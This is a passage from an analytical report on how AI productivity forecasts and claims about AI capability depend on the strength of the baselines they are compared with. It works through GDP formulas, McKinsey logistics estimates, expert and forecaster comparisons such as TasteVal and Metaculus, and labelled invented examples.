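over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the gain to less than 0.53%.

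A gain in routing or stock control enters this formula as the cost saving, so an error in the baseline carries straight through to GDP. In an invented example, optimization affects activities worth 3% of GDP, and half of that activity switches to a new method. If the method saves 10% compared with the incumbents, the gain is

3% × 50% × 10% = 0.15% of GDP

If the surviving gain over a strong baseline is only 1%, the same calculation gives

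3% × 50% × 1% = 0.015% of GDP

In a $30 trillion economy, a gain of 0.15% is worth $45 billion a year, and a gain of 0.015% is worth $4.5 billion. The difference would matter a great deal to a forecast for the logistics industry. For the whole economy, the difference of 0.135% is about a fifth of Acemoglu's ten-year total, and a much smaller share of the larger totals that other economists expect.

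The saving in the formula must also be a yearly cost saving, which many headline figures are not. Suppose a firm holds stock worth $10 million, and storage, spoilage and capital cost 20% of that value each year. Cutting the stock by 25% frees $2.5 million once but saves only $500,000 a year. If the firm's total costs are $100 million a year, the 25% cut in stock lowers them by 0.5%. Alibaba's 7% cut in stock likewise freed a large sum once but saved far less per year.

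### What recent forecasts assume

The 14 forecasts in Cunningham's collection range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to 30% annual growth in the world economy, from a model by the research group Epoch AI. The table shows four that are based on an explicit saving or productivity gain.

| Forecast | Share affected | Saving or productivity gain | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
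| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks | 27% of labour costs | 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | about 10% of GDP, later perhaps 15% | 25% of labour costs, later 40% | 0.15 points |
| OECD, for the US and UK | varies by sector and adoption | 30% | 0.4–1.3 points |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 60% of the economy | 30% | 2.8 points |

The forecasts assume fairly similar savings, but the share of the economy affected ranges from under 5% to 60%, which accounts for most of the difference between the forecasts. The last forecast also includes about one percentage point a year from faster innovation.

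In the OECD forecast, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues multiply the gain on a task by the share of tasks exposed to AI and by the share of firms that will use AI in their core business. They cite experiments in which AI raised productivity by about 14% in customer service and by up to 56% in coding, and use the average of the three most precise estimates, 30%, as the gain on a task. They assume that between 30% and about 60% of US firms will use AI this way by 2034, depending on whether it spreads as slowly as electricity or as fast as mobile phones.

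The experiments they describe cover office work such as answering customers, programming and writing, so a routing paper with a weak baseline has no effect on the 30% figure. A later OECD study, *AI meets trade* (2026), adds the effects of international trade and projects that AI will raise growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year, depending on the country.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how much the result depends on each number. It uses Hulten's theorem with nearly the same exposure as Acemoglu but projects a productivity boost of 175% on affected tasks, because newer models keep reducing the time that tasks take:

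0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%

This is 28 times Acemoglu's total, partly because the boost is larger and partly because the calculation leaves out his assumption that automation will be profitable for only 23% of exposed tasks. Including that assumption lowers the result to 4.6%. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it becomes less reliable when productivity on a task nearly triples.

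### McKinsey's 2018 estimates

The baseline matters more for claims about logistics and supply chains, which often come from consultants. In 2018, McKinsey Global Institute's *Notes from the AI frontier* examined more than 400 possible uses in 19 industries and estimated that deep learning could create $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion in value a year, about 40% of what all data analysis techniques could create.

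The paper compared AI with other analytics, a stronger baseline than most business claims use. Neural networks could improve on other techniques in 69% of the uses, were the only workable technique in 16%, and added little in the remaining 15%. On average, they raised the value of traditional analytics by 30% to 128%, depending on the industry.

FreightWaves, a trade publication, put the figure for transport and logistics at 89% and AI's potential value there at $400 billion to $500 billion a year. Synced (2018) gives $400 billion to $800 billion for retail. For supply chains and manufacturing together, Wladawsky-Berger (2018) reports $1.2 trillion to $2.0 trillion for AI, out of $3.6 trillion to $5.6 trillion for all analytics. If the rest of that total comes from other techniques, AI adds 50% to 56% to the value those techniques produce.

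FreightWaves describes the 89% as an improvement in performance, but the figure refers to added value. If traditional analytics would save a firm $100, AI would save $189. Such a lift is impossible where classical methods are already close to the optimum. In the invented example from the start of the report, the simple rule costs 115 units. The tuned classical method saves 13 of them and the learned method saves 14, a lift of about 8%. An 89% lift would require the learned method to save 24.6 units, which would bring the cost down to 90.4, below the minimum of 100.

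The 89% must therefore come largely from other kinds of work. One of McKinsey's examples of "logistics optimization" is a European trucking company that cut fuel costs by 15% with sensors and live coaching for its drivers. That could be a large, real saving, but it doesn't require better routes. In retail, the institute saw the most potential in marketing and sales, especially pricing, promotions and customer service, rather than in stock control.

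The institute also left reinforcement learning out of its estimates because few companies used it yet, so its figures don't cover most of the neural solvers that researchers have since tested on routing and scheduling. The institute added that the amounts were "not forecasts for a particular period", which readers can easily miss when someone quotes only the trillions.

### What the later savings were measured against

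More recent McKinsey articles give percentages that sound like test results. *Succeeding in the AI supply-chain revolution* (2021) credits AI with large improvements at "early adopters". *Harnessing the power of AI in distribution operations* gives ranges for distributors, which a McKinsey partner repeated in the magazine *Inbound Logistics* (2026).

Three sets of figures that don't mention AI are useful for comparison. McKinsey (2015) compared the best pharmaceutical companies with the rest of their industry. McKinsey's *Distribution network optimization* describes a North American tyre distributor that used analytics to redesign its network of more than 150 warehouses. SupplyChainBrain's *Driving a 30 Percent Inventory Reduction and Improved Collaboration* (2012) is a software vendor's account of a wireless company that installed the vendor's planning system.

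| Source of the saving | Reduction in inventory | Reduction in logistics costs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, early adopters (2021) | 35% | 15% | slower-moving competitors |
| AI, distributors | 20–30% | 5–20% | not stated |
| Best pharmaceutical companies (2015) | 12% | about 50% | sector average (inventory), median company (logistics) |
| Redesigned warehouse network | – | 10–15% | apparently the firm's earlier costs |
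| Planning software (2012) | 30% | – | the year before |

None of the rows compares AI with a tuned classical method, and the 2021 figures don't compare the same firms before and after they adopted AI. Early adopters may already have had better managers, newer warehouses or cleaner data. The pharmaceutical figures show that leading firms could have far lower logistics costs than their competitors years before the claim about AI.

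The figures for distributors are hard to interpret without a baseline. If they describe savings over the firms' earlier methods, the last two rows suggest that ordinary planning software could sometimes achieve as much. A consultancy and a vendor chose to publish those two success stories, so they, like the AI examples, show what is possible rather than what a typical firm should expect.

The 2021 article also reports that early adopters improved service levels by 65%. If service level means the percentage of orders a firm fills properly, this is possible only if competitors fill fewer than 61% properly. The figure may instead refer to a reduction in failed orders, but the article gives no definition.

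What counts as AI is unclear too. The 2021 article's list of AI-based products includes "dynamic planning optimization" and automation of the physical flow of goods. Such a product may use a neural network to forecast demand and a classical solver to plan deliveries. Attributing the whole saving to AI would then credit it with the solver's share.

The estimates have also grown over time. The 2018 paper estimated that better demand forecasts could lower inventory costs in consumer goods by 5%. The later articles report 20% to 35% less inventory, which would normally reduce the cost of holding stock by a similar percentage. Better technology may explain some of the increase, but the estimates cover different firms and uses of AI, so the increase doesn't measure progress.

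### Better methods and wider adoption

In the same example, a firm that switches from the simple rule to the learned method saves 14 units. Classical software could have saved 13 of them, or 93%, so only one depends on the network.

If AI is the reason the firm finally replaces its simple rule, AI deserves credit for all 14 units, not just the one, because the economy would otherwise have lost that money. The firm may have used the rule for twenty years while good classical solvers were available. GDP measures what firms actually produce, so forecasts of total output should compare AI with the method firms already use. A strong baseline is needed to estimate how much of the improvement would have happened without AI.

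Another hypothetical calculation separates the two effects. In it, 100 identical firms use the simple rule, and 20 of them would switch to tuned classical software over the next decade without AI. The table compares this baseline with three possible effects of AI.

| Case | Firms that switch | Saving per firm | Total saving | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 13 | 260 | – |
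| Learned method, same adoption | 20 | 14 | 280 | 20 |
| AI helps more firms install classical software | 60 | 13 | 780 | 520 |
| Learned method, wider adoption | 60 | 14 | 840 | 580 |

In the last row, AI contributes 580 units. Of these, 60 come from the better method, one for each firm that switches, and 520 come from the 40 firms that would otherwise have kept the simple rule. In the third row, AI contributes almost as much without improving on the best classical solution, so benchmarks that compare solution quality would show no gain.

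AI seems able to make good optimization cheaper to build. In the *FrontierOR* tests, Claude Fable 5 was given plain-language descriptions and wrote programs that rivalled Gurobi on 39% of tasks. A small haulage company that can't afford an operations research specialist might gain more from such a program than a large retailer gains from a slightly better stocking policy. AI can also lower running costs, as Alibaba's switch to a single network suggests.

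But this argument depends on AI removing whatever kept firms from adopting classical methods, and the price of software was often not the obstacle, since HGS and OR-Tools are free. McKinsey reports in the 2021 article that more than 60% of supply-chain planning projects run late or over budget, and that only 13% of executives consider their organizations sufficiently prepared to close their skills gaps. A firm with unreliable stock records will have trouble with any planning system, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. AI can deliver the 520 units only if it helps with data, installation and staff training as well as programming.

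Each firm's saving also has to cover the cost of adopting the software. If installing and running it costs each firm five units, the 40 extra firms in the example add 320 units instead of 520. AI could also help by making the software cheaper to develop, which would reduce that cost even if AI found no better routes.

### How many firms already use optimization software?

Forecasting the economic effect requires knowing what share of firms already plan with a good classical method, and that figure is hard to find. If most large shippers and retailers do, the potential gain is close to the gain that deep learning keeps over strong baselines. It is much larger if most still use spreadsheets or simple rules.

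Surveys of AI adoption don't provide this number. McKinsey's September 2024 survey of 40 distributors found that about 95% were exploring uses of AI, about 30% said they had enough talent to expand them, and fewer than 10% had a plan that set priorities. The sample is small, and the published answers don't show what the distributors used to set stock levels or plan routes. The national surveys behind the forecast by Filippucci and colleagues measure regular AI use in core business functions, so a firm with an excellent classical solver and a firm with a paper order book could both count as non-users.

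McKinsey's 2018 finding that AI could improve on other analytics in 69% of uses is no substitute for data on firms, because it counts possible applications. In an interactive summary of that paper, McKinsey Global Institute adds that a company must already be sophisticated in data analysis to benefit, since AI's main value is in improving existing techniques. If that is still true, the firms that can adopt AI most easily also have the strongest existing methods and the least to gain. Language models that write and explain optimization programs might change this, but showing that they do would require evidence from ordinary firms.

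The field tests described earlier are only weak evidence about the wider economy. Even within JD.com, the existing methods ranged from manual replenishment to an algorithm that beat a textbook base-stock rule, and large online retailers are unlikely to be typical.

A useful survey would ask firms how they make a specific decision. For example, it could ask whether they set reorder quantities by hand, in a spreadsheet, with a fixed rule in their purchasing software, or with an optimizer. It would also weight the answers by the value of the goods, because a few large firms may handle most of them. A forecaster could then replace the single saving of 10% or 1% with an average across the methods firms actually use.

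### Effects that optimization evidence doesn't measure

Most of the gain in the large forecasts comes from work other than optimization, such as using language models to draft documents, answer customers and write code. For much of this work, no classical program can serve as a baseline. Experiments instead compare similar workers with and without AI, and they can overstate the gain in other ways. Filippucci and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that controlled experiments may favour tasks on which AI does especially well.

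Even logistics firms have a lot of such work. McKinsey's *Beyond automation* estimates that generative AI could be worth roughly $190 billion in travel and logistics and could cut the time to produce shipping and other documents by up to 60%. That estimate doesn't depend on whether HGS beats a neural network at routing.

*AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, uses a different kind of calculation to estimate the total effect so far. It multiplies the increase in working hours spent with generative AI by the efficiency gains found in studies. This gives a boost of 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the past year, which the article calls "almost certainly too generous". That estimate is still several times Acemoglu's yearly figure.

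Research could be a much larger channel. A better stocking rule brings a lasting but one-time reduction in costs, while faster research can raise the growth rate itself. An extra percentage point of annual growth would make the economy about 22% larger after 20 years than it would otherwise be. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* accepts that Acemoglu's formula is simple but objects that he claims to cover AI's whole economic effect while leaving out the most important channels. It argues that productivity growth could double if deep learning allowed more scientific fields to advance by using computing power.

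Economists disagree about how far this can go. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI's effect on research and development, reviews both sides. In one model, a single slow step limits a whole research project even if AI speeds up most of the others. In another, growth can still accelerate without limit if automation advances fast enough. Epoch AI's forecast of 30% growth likewise depends on AI automating most tasks within decades, and its lead developer does not personally expect such growth in the US in the next ten years.

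## What this means for trusting claims about AI capability

Economic forecasts depend on claims about what AI can do, and few readers can repeat the tests behind those claims. But readers can work out whether a claim depends on a baseline, and how much weak baselines should lower their confidence in a reported win.

### How often a reported win is right

In an invented example, researchers test 100 new methods. Twenty of them truly beat the best rival, and 95% of those, or 19, report a win. The other 80 do not beat the best rival, but weak baselines let 60% of them, or 48, report a win too. The share of reported wins that are right is

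19 / (19 + 48) = 28%

If strong baselines cut the 60% to 5%, only four of the 80 report a win, and the share rises to

19 / (19 + 4) = 83%

Both cases contain the same 20 real advances. The general formula is

chance that a reported win is right = t × w / (t × w + (1 − t) × f)

where t is the share of methods that truly beat the best rival, w is the share of those that report a win, and f is the share of the others that report one.

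The result depends heavily on t, the share of new methods that beat the best rival. If t is 50%, a reported win is real 61% of the time even with weak baselines. If t is 2%, a reported win is real 3% of the time with weak baselines and 28% with strong ones. Routing with 100 customers probably resembles the 2% case, because HGS leaves so little room for improvement. A surprising win there needs a second test even when the baseline is strong.

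A second test helps a lot. Suppose other researchers use strong baselines to retest all 67 reported wins from the first case. About 18 of the 19 real advances would win again, but only two or three of the 48 false ones would, so 88% of the repeated wins would be real. This assumes that the second test doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first.

Nobody has measured f for operations research, and the audit of fluid equations counted unfair comparisons, not false wins.

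### Which claims need a baseline

| Claim | How to check it | What a weak rival can distort |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system proved a theorem | Software checks every step of the proof | Nothing about whether the theorem is true |
| A solver found a new best-known solution | A short program recalculates the cost and checks the constraints | How impressive the record is |
| A new method costs 5% less than existing software | Repeat the test with the best software, properly tuned | The size of the gain, or whether there is one |
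| A model outperforms experts | Repeat the test with other experts under the same conditions | The size of the lead, or whether there is one |

To check a proof by computer, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from the rules. If the program accepts the proof and the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the theorem is true regardless of how well other methods would have done.

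A CVRPLib routing record stands whatever solver produced it, because a checker can add up the distances and confirm that every customer gets one visit and no van is overloaded. But a record doesn't prove that its method is the best available. A commercial solver beat four of AlphaEvolve's mathematical records within weeks. A single proof or record also doesn't show how many attempts failed, so a claim that a system *usually* succeeds needs a count of all attempts.

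The last two kinds of claim depend on what the AI is compared with. Most of the evidence so far compares it with other software, but the most striking claims compare it with people, who are harder to choose and to test fairly.

### Experts who plan AI research

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models plan AI research. On each of eight tasks, the model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent carries them out. Human experts directed the same coding agent. Both sides had 40 hours of GPU time and 120 hours overall. The main measure is

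compute multiplier = GPU time the best expert needs for a given score / GPU time the model needs for it

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

The experts were a strong baseline in most respects. All 24 had research experience related to their task and had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They earned an average of $119 an hour, and each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field before starting. The median expert worked for 67 hours, and none ran out of time. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best human attempt on each task with the average of six runs of each model, which favours the humans.

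Even so, the 24 experts averaged three per task across eight tasks, and their results varied widely. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three people scores on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten scores 1.54 above it, so more experts per task would have made the baseline stronger.

The multiplier of 2.3 is also partly indirect. Jaffe and Sherburn measured Opus 5.5 against an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and used other models to convert the result into human units. The lead is smaller when the final scores are compared directly. Opus 5.5 improved on a naive solution by 14% more than the best expert did, with an interval of 1% to 31%.

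Clear and rapid scoring may have helped the models too. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts never worked with the scoring method hidden, so 0.54 is a lower limit on how the model would compare with experts under the same condition. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

Cost, however, favors the model. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average and an Opus 5.5 run cost $282, so one human attempt cost as much as about 32 attempts by the model.

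The experts were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. That rule suits a comparison of people with machines, but a laboratory could also employ experts who use AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, let its two human participants use an AI coding assistant. The benchmark's own agent scored below the stronger participant on most tasks, although neither side was consistently ahead. With two people per task, the result depends on whether the baseline is the better attempt or the average.

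### Professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professionals ("Pros") since 2024. The questions concern events that haven't happened yet, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, so no model can have learned the answers in training. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the Pros is

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / Pros' probability for it)

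If the bots give an event 70%, the Pros give it 80%, and it happens, the score is −13. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
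| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest gap between the Pro and bot teams. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal. In spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% interval ran from a 4.9-point Pro lead to a 2.4-point bot lead.

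The Pros are a strong baseline. Each has forecast at least 176 questions that have since resolved and, by Metaculus's estimate, ranks in the top 0.1% of the platform's forecasters. Metaculus pays them so that they give the questions enough attention. For the bot team, it picks the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros didn't answer, so that bots aren't chosen for being lucky on the shared questions.

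According to Metaculus, the Pros had two days per question in the second quarter of 2025 and could discuss their forecasts, while the bots had two hours. Two hours is plenty for a program, but the longer window may have let the Pros use later news. The Pros also improved as they learned to work together, so the bots could have improved even if their score against the Pros stayed the same.

The outcome also depends on which bots are included. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, and four of the ten Pros each beat every bot. So although a team of the best bots is close to a team of Pros, a typical bot is not.

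The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim based on a weaker test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that the superforecasters' forecasts are two years old and that the newer models answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment, Hatch's firm, sells human forecasts, but these objections to the test's design don't depend on who raises them. Metaculus avoids both problems because its teams answer the same questions in the same season and the Pros confer.

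ForecastBench also has a very simple baseline, which is to copy the market price that comes with some of its questions. A forum post, *The copier line*, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. If that is right, parity on those questions is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

### Most human baselines are poorly documented

TasteVal and Metaculus describe their human baselines unusually well. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 146 papers included a human baseline and 305 did not.

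Small changes in a test can reverse the ranking of models and people, so having a human baseline is not enough. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human score, another 28 didn't state how many people took part, and only one mentioned a time limit. The study then tested 153 people on 960 image questions under four conditions. People were right 67% of the time when they saw the image for 0.08 seconds before reading the question, and 81% of the time when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat people in the first of these conditions and only six did in the second.

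A careful protocol can still put human participants at a disadvantage. On one of the benchmarks, which asks about small details in large pictures, the published human score was 99%, but participants in the new study reached only 61% at best. They couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. The two scores also come from different selections of questions and answer formats.

Claims that a model can do "a day's work" also depend on knowing how long the work takes a person. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) checked about fifteen well-known benchmarks for AI agents and found that only GAIA clearly reports human times for each level of difficulty. Estimates are a poor substitute for measured times. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts estimated that a set of professional tasks would take 1.70 hours on average, but other experts needed 1.37 hours, so the estimate was 24% too high. The paper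 puts the error at 33%, apparently because it compared the measured time with the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours.

Researchers also disagree about which people to compare AI with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That comparison tests whether AI matches people in general, while TasteVal's comparison with experts tests whether it could do a specialist's job. The two can give different results. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, language models had overtaken the average member of the public at forecasting by October 2025 but still trailed superforecasters.

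Better reporting would at least let readers see what a test measures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers with a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the test conditions, and for developers without one to explain why.

### When a test understates AI

The opposite error occurs when a badly prepared AI system is compared with a strong baseline. In the invented example with strong baselines, only one of the 20 real advances is reported as a failure, along with 76 of the other methods. If poor tuning made ten of the 20 fail instead of one, 10 of the 86 reported failures, or 12%, would be real advances.

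Too little time can lower an agent's score. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write useful training tasks for other models. The agent Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes. To find out whether a task was too easy or too hard, it had to run the other model on it, which takes time.

A model's measured capability also depends on how much it reasons. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. When the researchers also made it keep thinking between experiments, it reached 2.11. The interval for 0.58 lies entirely below 1 and the interval for 2.11 lies entirely above it, so the same model was clearly worse than the best expert with the least reasoning and clearly better with the most.

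Testing AI models with a simple prompt may understate their ability more at some times than at others. Metaculus runs its own bots, which use different models but the same simple prompt. The best one came second in the second quarter of 2025, but in spring 2026 Metaculus found none in the top ten. Results from those bots alone would have understated how well AI could forecast in 2026.

Operations research has similar cases. A3C lost to a stocking rule that DCL later beat, and DeepStock's training algorithm worked well only with built-in stocking formulas. Google's researchers make the same complaint about the first outside test of AlphaChip. A failed test is therefore evidence only about the configuration tested until capable people have tried hard to make the technology work.

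Whether it is worse to overstate or understate a model's ability depends on the decision. A firm buying software loses money if a weak baseline makes the product look better than it is. A developer checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon has more to fear from a test that understates the model's ability, because a user with a better prompt might later uncover it.

### Questions to ask about a claim

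- **Is there a stronger rival?** FunSearch beat HGS on the large Belgian delivery instances, but it would probably have lost to AILS-II.
- **Did both sides get the same tuning?** NeuroLKH's lead over LKH mostly disappeared once researchers tuned LKH.
- **What does the reported time cover?** The 12 hours that LKH-3 supposedly needed for one routing problem were the time for 10,000.
- **Did both sides have the same information?** In Barati and Hu's inventory benchmark, a network beat an optimizer only when the network alone knew the demand pattern.
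- **How did the test cases get into the test?** DeepStock's gain was far larger on products that Alibaba had picked for their stock problems than across all imported products.
- **Under what conditions did people take the test?** In the image study by Kang and colleagues, most models beat people who got only a glimpse, but not people who could take their time.
- **How hard did anyone try to get the best out of the AI?** With more time, Kimi K3's score on *AutoDataBench* almost tripled.
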